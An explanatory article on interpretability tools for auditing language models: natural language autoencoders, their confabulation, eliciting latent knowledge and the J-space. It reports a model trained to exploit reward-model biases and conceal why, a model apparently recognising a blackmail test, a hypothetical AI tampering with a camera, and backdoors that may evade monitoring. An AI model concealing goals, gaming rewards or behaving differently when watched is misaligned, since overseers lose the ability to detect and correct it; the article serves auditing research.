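For a more realistic test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its hidden aim was to please reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Those researchers first trained it on text that included documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal the reason.

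The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know about the original experiment. It could talk to the model, and in different versions of the test it could also search the training data, use an SAE or use an NLA. To succeed, its report had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models, not just list the habits. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using rules that two researchers had adjusted until its grades matched their own on 22 reports.

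In earlier work, an SAE helped auditors only when its training data included the invented documents. The researchers therefore trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text that did not include these documents.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions that linked the habit to known biases of reward models.

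NLAs also raised the success rate when agents could search all the training data. They made no difference when agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents. Agents with only the pretraining data did better than agents with all the data, because agents with all the data mostly looked for the problem in the later stages of training. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the experiment.

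The gain is large compared with the alternatives, but most audits still failed, and NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. The result also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on activations from a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular habits but not reward models.

It is also unclear how much of the information came from the activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights contained knowledge of the fictitious study. The source of a correct answer may not matter to an auditor, but a faithful translation of an activation should include only information contained in that activation.

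### Five hundred tokens for every activation

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing one layer at every position of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer conversations impractical. Monitoring every token while a model trains is infeasible with an NLA, but might be possible with simpler tools such as linear probes.

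Training also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Training Karvonen and colleagues' oracle for a model more than twice that size took 90 hours on one newer processor.

An NLA is also trained on one model, but it can often work on lightly modified copies of that model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports little loss in FVE on such copies. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers trained on four ordinary models to versions that had learned to hide a secret word. The verbalizers named the word at 14% to 27% of positions.

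To cover a text with fewer descriptions, Bazzani and Mossing average the activations from a stretch of tokens and describe the average. With stretches of 64 tokens, 157 descriptions would cover a 10,000-token conversation. Averaging suits information that persists over many tokens. When a model made up the result of a broken tool, descriptions of longer stretches revealed this more often, up to the length of the made-up passage. Averaging made secret words harder to find because they mostly showed up at the start of the model's reply.

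They also improved the descriptions by giving the verbalizer both activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions. Rewarding true claims about the text in a short final stage of training reduced confabulation, but using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague.

Scores on every test improved during the first 100 training steps, but by step 500 the descriptions had become worse at identifying the period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction was still improving. This is probably because training rewards whatever helps to rebuild the activation, which may not be what an auditor needs to know.

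### Contents without a mechanism

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and some of that may be impossible to put into words. Even a description with a perfect score would cover only the contents of one activation, not which weights produced them or what later layers do with them. If a network computed the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 10, "the sum is 55" would be a true description of its final activation whether it had used a loop or a formula.

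The verbalizer is also a large language model that nobody fully understands. It may add inferences of its own, and researchers can't trace a sentence it writes to the part of the activation that led to it. A Predictive Concept Decoder partly allows such tracing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use NLAs mainly to suggest explanations, which they check by other means. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem. The graph also showed that the model attended to both answers when it replied, but more strongly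 to its own.

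## Whether those descriptions are true

A high FVE means that a description carries enough information for the reconstructor to rebuild most of an activation, but the description can still be false. Similarly, "turn left at the old bakery" will get you to the right street if everyone knows which building that is, even if it was never a bakery.

Researchers can check some claims in a description directly against the text the model was reading. If the description mentions a king, they can see whether the text does too. They have no comparable record of what the model plans or suspects, and auditors care most about claims of that kind.

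### Themes, names and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split each description into claims and compared them with the text. About 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims that named something and 24% of claims about finer details. For a passage on Korean history, the verbalizer correctly identified the subject but named a set of royal annals that the passage didn't mention. Most of the false claims were, like this one, related to the text.

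When the researchers compared the descriptions of a text's last ten tokens, claims that recurred were more likely to be true. They therefore look for recurring themes and give little weight to a detail that appears only once.

They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, it worsened more when they deleted a true claim than a false one, and more when a deleted false claim was related to the text than when it was unrelated. So truth seems to help reconstruction, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. The share of false claims also stayed roughly the same throughout training, though it should have fallen if training strongly rewarded truth.

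The verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a private code. Denamganaï's proof shows that the FVE alone could not reveal one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, which suggests that the reconstructor relies mostly on the words' ordinary meanings.

### Mostly unsupported, but useful

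Anthropic also released NLAs for four open models, and their descriptions are less accurate. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge compare the descriptions' claims with the source text. The text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims, depending on the open model. These figures exclude predictions about later text and claims about the model's hidden computation, which the judge couldn't check.

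In one example, the text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description of the activation gives a person's real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but a reader would correctly gather that the text is about somebody's real name.

This helps explain why the descriptions were still useful. A second judge that saw only a description correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about features of the text, such as its topic or tense. It also picked the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

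Lek and colleagues then made the questions harder by pairing similar texts that have opposite answers. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" share almost all their words, so knowing the topic doesn't help to answer "Who lent the book?" For this test, they trained their own NLAs for three open models, following Anthropic's recipe. Without a description, the judge could only guess. The descriptions became more informative about the particular text during reinforcement learning. With descriptions from the start of that training, the judge typically gave the right answer a probability of about 60% to 67%, and with later ones about 68% to 82%.

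The descriptions also became less truthful as the FVE rose. The share of unsupported claims increased by up to 11 percentage points, and writing faults such as repetition and contradiction became more numerous. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat in their Claude models as reconstruction improved. The difference might come from the models or from how each team judged claims.

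### An NLA trained to start with falsehoods

Denamganaï cites an experiment that separates reconstruction from truth more sharply. The experimenters trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with the usual warm start on Claude's summaries. For another, they told Claude to write statements that were related to the text but entirely false. Both NLAs then went through the same reinforcement learning, and a newer Claude model judged whether their claims fitted the text:

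| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims that fitted the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims that fitted the text at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training made its claims very slightly more accurate and the normal NLA's claims much less accurate.

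The experimenters suggest two explanations. A few true fragments may be enough to rebuild most of an activation. Claude also almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write falsehoods, and the paragraph about that word matters most for reconstruction. An NLA whose warm start used only those final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67.

The other explanation is that the falsehoods follow a pattern. Suppose Claude tends to describe recipes as instructions for making pottery. The reconstructor could learn that "pottery" means a recipe, and the false description would work as well for reconstruction as a true one.

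A separate experiment with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model suggests that false details can carry information. About 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in its descriptions were not in the text. Yet replacing these details with others of the same type lowered the FVE by 0.22, while rewriting the topic and style and keeping the details lowered it by only 0.07.

Training can remove content that doesn't help reconstruction. In another version of the warm start, every description ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer stopped writing this sentence within 100 training steps. Descriptions have a limited length, and a sentence that is always the same takes up space without helping the reconstructor. A false sentence that varies with the activation can still help reconstruction, so training may keep it.

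The warm-start experiments used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, so they may exaggerate the problem for larger models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was far more accurate even though its FVE was lower, at about 0.61, which also shows that FVE is a poor guide to whether the descriptions are true.

### Four directions and one guess

Some true information can't improve the reconstruction score. Lek and colleagues show this with an activation that is equally likely to point in any of four directions: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The reconstructor guesses a single direction, and its error is the squared distance from the guess to the activation.

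Suppose the reconstructor has no description and guesses "right". The error is 0 if the activation points right, 4 if it points left, and 2 if it points up or down, so the average is 2. Suppose instead that the description correctly says "horizontal", which rules out up and down. If the reconstructor guesses "right" again, the error is equally likely to be 0 or 4, so the average is still 2, and no other guess does better.

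In general, the lowest possible average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Right and left cancel out, so μ is zero, just as it is for all four directions together. The description "horizontal" halves the number of possibilities, but the verbalizer gets no reward for it.

Lek and colleagues' remedy, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to denoise. Suppose the activation points right, at (1, 0), the noise has a typical size of 0.6 in each direction, and the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5). Without a description, there is about a 51% chance that the activation points right, a 44% chance that it points up, and a 5% chance that it points in one of the other two directions. The best estimate is then (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, which changes the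 best estimate to (0.91, 0) and reduces the squared error to 0.008.

The reconstructor doesn't need the description when there is almost no noise, because the activation is still visible. When there is almost nothing but noise, it is again limited to a single guess. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels and rewards descriptions that lower the total.

The researchers compared the two methods on three models. The table gives the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support:

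| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | Same recipe, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The judge's accuracy on questions about the text changed by less than one percentage point between the last two columns, and Flow-NLA's descriptions had fewer writing faults. This is an improvement, but most claims were still unsupported. The new reward still favours whatever text helps to predict the activation, whether or not the text is true.

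A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. In the experiment with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the experimenter also rewarded names and numbers in the descriptions that appeared in the source text. Over 800 further training steps, the share of names and numbers that appeared there rose from 12% to 42%, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. This reward counts only exact matches, so it gives no credit for a true paraphrase. Bazzani and Mossing found that rewarding true claims can also make descriptions vague.

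Lek and colleagues object that a reward based on the source text would push descriptions away from what can be learned only from the activation. The verbalizer receives only the activation, so it can't copy the text, but it could learn to describe the text, which auditors can already read, and leave out other information in the activation.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

Even a true description may contain no new information about the model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested Patchscopes and a verbalizer trained on Pan and colleagues' question-answering data, but not NLAs.

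They first repeated a test from earlier work, in which a model reads text about, say, the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the model's activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the trained verbalizer was right 64% of the time, and so was the ordinary model, which read the text and the question but received no activations. With a Mistral model, the ordinary model did better, at 68% against the verbalizer's 61%. A good score on this test therefore doesn't show that the verbalizer has learned anything about the other model beyond the text that model read.

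To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and sports, and trained the target model on their biographies. The target learned these facts, but a verbalizer that had not been trained on the biographies never got one right. The researchers then trained the verbalizer on the biographies and paired it with a target that had not been trained on them. The verbalizer gave the answers from the biographies 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question.

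The target's activations couldn't have contained those facts, so the verbalizer must have recognised the person's name and supplied the rest from memory, or guessed. Each question had few possible answers, so some guesses were probably right by luck, but luck is a poor explanation for the higher scores.

An NLA's verbalizer also starts as a copy of a language model, so it could add information in the same way. This may have helped in Anthropic's audit of a misaligned model, where the verbalizer started as a copy of the model being audited. The added information would mislead auditors if the audited model did not contain it.

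### Does the model suspect a test?

Developers test whether models behave badly, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model reads that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

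Nobody can look up what the model really believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions that should affect its suspicion and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and flagged the response if any of them mentioned an evaluation. They ran three tests:

1. They compared 16 evaluations with real use. They flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts of their colleagues' coding sessions. On 10 of the 16 evaluations they flagged more than 5% of responses, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing.
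2. They calculated the difference between the model's activations for a prompt that says it is being tested and for a similar prompt that doesn't. Adding this difference to the model's activations increased the share of flagged responses on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced the share.
3. They had Claude rewrite the prompts from 11 evaluations to be more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from somebody who had just made a compound in a laboratory. The share of flagged responses fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

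The descriptions clearly depend on something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that it needn't be a belief. A state that represents artificial-sounding prompts, or the format of exam questions, would also be more common in evaluations and weaken when the prompts were made realistic.

The second test partly answers this, because the researchers derived the change from an explicit statement about testing rather than from a difference in format. But a model can represent the topic of testing without representing that it is being tested. This could easily happen in conversations like the two flagged coding sessions, which were both about designing evaluations.

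The measurement also misses some of the model's suspicion. On the blackmail test, the model mentioned its suspicion in writing more often than the descriptions did, probably because 50 points cover little of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the results only to compare evaluations or conditions. Such comparisons can show which version of a test seems more realistic to a model, but not how strongly the model suspects it is being tested.

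Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that if we simply asked the model afterwards, it might lie, or might work out only then that it had been in a test. They speculate that a verbalizer is less able to add such inferences, because it receives a single activation. But Li and colleagues' verbalizers added facts that the activations did not contain, which is a reason for caution.

### Identifying a state without describing it

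Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem lies in what reconstruction requires. Suppose a state is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state and may be enough to reconstruct it without the second part, which describes what the state does.

If the first part of a description is enough for the reconstructor, deleting the second part doesn't change the score. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only if the new words change the reconstructed activation. Changing the state inside the model could show which version is right, because the versions imply different effects on the model's output.

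Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' deletion test doesn't answer this argument, because every claim they deleted was about the text. Their experiment with the reward for even numbers comes closer, because the edited descriptions changed how often the model chose an odd number. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice, but say the state could be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief about them. In any case, the evidence came from changing the model, not from the reconstruction score.

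Denamganaï tested how far success at identification differs from success at description, using about 95 real chatbot conversations for each of two models. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and up to eight false versions, each with one or two claims changed, for example from trademark law to copyright law. Various judges then tried to rank the true account above the false ones. On Denamganaï's scale, 0% means a judge did no better than with evidence from an unrelated conversation, and 100% means a perfect ranking.

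When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, judges using the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 58% to 74%, so they could often tell which conversation an account described. When the alternatives were the altered versions, a language model scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B from the NLA descriptions, but 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. An activation oracle for Gemma scored 19%, no better than the NLA, although Denamganaï gave it only one general request to describe the text.

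For Qwen, a reconstructor from a different NLA ranked the accounts about as well as the one trained with the verbalizer, so a private code does not seem to be the main cause. Denamganaï suggests that the training objective is the cause, because it never requires a description to rule out a false alternative.

Denamganaï also examined whether a hint in the prompt had changed the models' answers to multiple-choice questions, which can't be determined from the conversation alone. Running the models again without the hint showed whether their answers changed. A linear probe could detect the hint's effect from the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

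Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, found much the same when the influence was a user's opinion, a claim about what most people think, or a series of examples with the same answer. Sood trained a simple classifier on the words in the descriptions and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On survey questions, the classifier could predict which answer the model gave (at least 0.98) and, where Sood could measure this, which answer the influence favoured (0.81 to 0.92). It was only slightly better than guessing at predicting whether the influence had changed the answer (0.58 to 0.60).

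On another dataset, the last score rose to between 0.83 and 0.92. But that dataset had only 32 distinct questions, so similar wording may have helped the classifier.

To find out why the descriptions left this information out, Sood added a sentence to each one saying either that the user's opinion had influenced the model or that it had not. The reconstructor did no better with the true sentence than with the false one. This is direct evidence for Šekrst and Geld's argument, at least in two fairly small models. Training doesn't reward a verbalizer for reporting why a model gave its answer if the report doesn't improve the reconstruction.

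Sood's work also gives reason for caution about automated judges, which produced many of the measurements above. Sood planted a word in every description from runs where the influence had worked, and in no others. A language model asked to tell the two groups apart did not detect the word.

Šekrst and Geld propose three rules for using NLA descriptions as evidence. Researchers should test a sample of the claims about what a state does by changing that state in the model. They should report those claims separately from the words that merely identify the state, and publish how often the checkable claims are false as a minimum estimate of how often the rest are. The last rule is only a rough guide, because a verbalizer may not make both kinds of claim equally often or equally badly.

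Researchers can follow the first rule without much extra work by reusing the method that changed the rabbit into a mouse and editing one claim at a time. If an edit leaves the reconstructed activation the same, the FVE is not evidence for that claim. If the activation changes, researchers can check whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. They could also retrain the model to make claims about it easier to check, but they would then be studying a different model.

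## Whether a model's concepts have human equivalents

All these descriptions use existing human words, which may not fit what a model represents. A model trained to answer in human terms may also learn to report what a person would believe, even when its activations contain better information.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the risk of misleading answers with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI takes a given sequence of actions. The AI then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks just as good.

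To predict the video correctly after tampering, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a second part, the reporter, to read those activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the answers for cases they fully understand and hope the reporter will also answer truthfully in harder cases.

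Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds the relevant facts in the activations and puts them into human terms. For example, the predictor may have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person thinks only about whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the diamond's location and picks the matching category. A human simulator instead answers with what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video.

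| What happens | Human-checked answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on the pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A robber hides the theft behind a picture that visibly tears | No | No | No |
| A robber swaps it for a perfect fake | None available | No | Yes |

The reporters disagree only in the last row, where nobody can supply a reliable answer. If people answered anyway, they would say "yes", and training would favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues argue that both reporters fit the data perfectly, so the data give us no reason to expect the honest one. They don't claim to know which reporter training would produce.

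### Better feedback and its limits

One remedy is to collect better answers by having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then record what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one of them. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, who never thinks of that weakness, would now make mistakes in training. A reporter that simulates a viewer who checks all 100 would still answer correctly in training, and would fail only later, if the AI exploited something that no person knows about, such as an undiscovered quirk of transistors.

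Another remedy is to penalise complicated reporters, since a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the translator also gets more complicated as the predictor grows and its variables become less like ours, so it could become more complicated than the simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the details of the predictor's activations. A simulator could earn this reward too, by using those details as random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the video.

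In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers have no measurements of sunshine, so they can't reward it for being right about whether the sun was out. A system that says what its evaluators would accept can get as much reward in training as one that gives its own best estimate.

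The theorem shows that such training can't guarantee an honest system, though it might still produce one. The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine how a system computes its answers, which is one of the stronger reasons to want interpretability. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a method based on behaviour, in which researchers train a language model under evaluators of varying quality and then ask it to answer as if for an ideal one. Since no ideal evaluator was used in training, the theorem's limit seems to apply here too.

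### Concepts that two observers must share

Finding the direct translator would be easier if models and people tended to form the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Natural Latents* that they often do. Babies can learn a word from a few examples, so they must already have a short list of things it is likely to mean. Neural networks contain many representations that people recognise, and different networks seem to converge on similar ones.

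Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that would guarantee this. They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each observer explains the observations with a latent, a variable that neither of them observes directly. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
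2. Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times, and X₁ and X₂ are the first and second thousand flips. If we know the bias, the first thousand flips don't help us predict the second thousand. We can also estimate the bias from either set and get nearly the same answer, so the bias is approximately a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is another example. We can measure it from a small region, and once we know it, observing the molecules in one region gives us almost no help in predicting those in a distant one.

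By the theorem, if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, Bob's latent determines Alice's, whatever concepts Bob uses. This is because X₁ and X₂ each contain all the information in Alice's latent, so they share that information. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must contain the information in Alice's. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and Alice and Bob have the same concept under different names.

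Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more from it. He could also use X₂. Alice's latent follows from each choice only if it satisfies redundancy.

This is encouraging for some kinds of translation. An AI that models a gas molecule by molecule has variables very unlike ours, but they still determine the temperature. Similarly, if "the diamond is in the vault" is a natural latent over observations that people and an AI predict equally well, and the AI's variables satisfy mediation, then those variables determine whether the diamond is in the vault.

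### When the guarantee fails

Real concepts don't meet the conditions exactly, but Wentworth and Lorell show that the theorem still holds approximately when the errors are small. Suppose Alice wants to know only whether heads or tails came up more often in the first thousand flips, while Bob's concept is the coin's exact bias. If all biases are equally likely, someone who sees only the second thousand flips has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about Alice's answer. (A fair coin flip has an uncertainty of 1 bit.) The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias is uncertain about Alice's answer by at most about 0.12 bits on average.

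The average uncertainty is low because most coins clearly favour one side. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of coins with a bias between 47% and 53%, for which Alice's two possible answers can be almost equally likely. A translation that is nearly perfect on average can therefore be almost useless in a few cases.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other things. People often want a translation because a model predicts something better than they do. In the vault example, people can't predict the effects of an attack that exploits an unknown quirk of transistors, so the theorem doesn't apply to those observations.

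A natural latent may also not exist. If X₁ and X₂ are single flips of the coin, they are related, since heads on one makes heads on the other more likely. But neither flip determines the other, so no informative variable can be worked out with certainty both from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, and no latent can satisfy both conditions.

The guarantee also holds in only one direction unless both latents are natural. If a human concept is natural, a model's variables determine it, but the model may have many other concepts that human concepts don't determine. The theorem doesn't show how to find the translation or how complicated it will be. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

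Christiano and colleagues worry more about "messy" mismatches than about an AI that thinks in terms of atoms. In a messy mismatch, the model's variables are neither more detailed nor more general versions of ours. They suggest that language models may already do some processing that has no short explanation.

### Teaching people new concepts

If people lack a concept, they may be able to learn it from the model. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, which mastered chess solely by playing against itself. They extracted concepts that seemed to go beyond human chess knowledge and selected positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied the concepts, and all got better at solving such positions.

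The result is encouraging because people could learn concepts from a system that plays better than any person. But the study had only four players, all of them among the people best prepared to learn new chess ideas. Better play also doesn't show that a grandmaster has formed the same concept as AlphaZero. A player might find the right moves by a different rule, just as the loop and the formula for adding whole numbers give the same answers. A name would make the concept easier to discuss, but it would be misleading if the player and AlphaZero applied it to different positions.

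Teaching people everything a model has learned may also be too slow. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to speed up ordinary science, so that human understanding keeps pace with the model. They object that training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than finding out why it happens. For example, a successor to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far fewer resources to train than a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does.

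"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers searching for the set of concepts that would help people predict best, and having people adopt it. In the worst case, that set would not include familiar concepts such as "diamond" and "robber". People could then predict the security camera's video very well but would be no closer to knowing whether the diamond is still in the vault.

### Choosing the words first

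Another approach starts with a list of human concepts and measures how much of a model they can account for. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, do this for image classifiers without changing the classifier. For each class, a language model suggests 25 visual concepts, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for cats. CLIP, a separate model that compares pictures with text, then scores how well each concept matches each part of an image. The method looks for directions that make

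A ≈ S Wᵀ

Each row of A holds the classifier's activations at one place in an image, and the matching row of S holds CLIP's scores for the 25 concepts at that place. The method learns only W, which gives each concept a direction in the classifier's activation space. Earlier methods learned S and W together, so people had to guess afterwards what each direction meant. For a new image, the method keeps W fixed and estimates the strength of each concept from the classifier's own activations.

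The researchers replaced the classifier's activations with ones rebuilt from the named concepts, and its top answer stayed the same on 500 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They then added the most important concepts one at a time to see how quickly the prediction recovered, and removed them to see how quickly it got worse. The named concepts scored 0.973 for adding and 0.902 for removing, where higher is better. FACE, the best earlier method, doesn't name its concepts and scored 0.952 and 0.939.

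On this task, human words therefore did slightly better than unrestricted directions on one test and nearly as well on the other. FACE may have done better there because it can use any direction that affects the classifier's decision, including directions that match nothing on a list. As with the neuron in the chest X-ray model, a name could also be wrong if two things usually occur together, such as pointy ears and whiskers.

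Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, show how to limit what such a list can miss. If later layers can magnify a change in the activations by at most a factor of L, then

error in the output ≤ L × error in the rebuilt activations

where both errors are averages over the inputs (root mean squares). With an L of 3 and an activation error of 0.02, the output error is at most 0.06. The bound is a practical way to check whether a set of concepts is large enough, but it says nothing about whether people understand them. In this framework, a concept is any function that gives each input a number from 0 to 1.

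### What a language model is ready to say

Language models produce words, so some of their internal representations might be easier to put into words than others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this in several Claude models. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) compares the result to how people are aware of only a small part of what their brains do.

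The researchers use a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change to an activation affects what the model is likely to say, then or later. For each layer, they compute the matrix

J = average of ∂h′ / ∂h

where h is an activation at that layer and h′ is the last layer's activation at the same or a later position. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's own normalisation and unembedding gives a ranked list of tokens. Golden's linear maps reproduce a model's output exactly for one input, whereas this matrix is approximate but works for every input.

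For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list for the middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, replacements like this produced the expected answer for 70% of 50 similar prompts.

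The researchers call the part of activation space that these directions describe the J-space. They typically describe an activation with at most 25 of the directions, which account for no more than 10% of its variance. Even for a single concept with an ordinary name, the J-space holds only about 6% to 7% of the variance in the model's representation. That small part has the most effect on what the model reports. When the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, swapping only the J-space part put the new item among its five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger remainder.

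Much of the 90% of a model that lies outside the J-space seems to be grammar and bookkeeping, which people could describe with some effort, rather than concepts foreign to them. The model can also move information into the J-space when a task requires it. In one experiment, the model continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own lines in the right places, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared there, and the model answered "46".

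They then replaced the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The model's answer changed to "65", but when it was only continuing the passage, its line breaks stayed where they were. The model evidently can use line length without relying on the form in which it reports it. Someone who read only the J-space during the writing task would have missed the line length completely.

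The lens also has gaps because it has only one direction for each token. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words, which the reader has to connect. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, calls it very unlikely that a model's concepts match its tokens one to one. Many models split numbers into single digits, but probably still have a direction for twenty-two. The researchers have extended the lens to some phrases. They also found lists of tokens they could not interpret, and they don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or something they failed to recognise.

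### Information that may never reach words

These results suggest how a backdoor, a rule that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input, could go unnoticed. Suppose somebody trains a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain date. The model has to recognise the date, but it doesn't have to represent the date's role as a trigger in a form it can report. If it processes the date as automatically as it processes line length, the lens may show nothing unusual. A verbalizer could also miss the rule, or give a plausible but false explanation instead.

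On prompts without the date, the activations may contain no information about the trigger. The rule would then exist only in the weights, and even a perfect description of those activations would omit it.

The lens can reveal some hidden tendencies. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed the words "secretly" and "trick" at the start of responses that looked normal. Such words could warn an auditor that something is wrong, but they wouldn't necessarily reveal what triggers it. The researchers caution that training might reinforce a bad behaviour until it no longer passes through the J-space, and they don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model.

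## Training models to be easier to read

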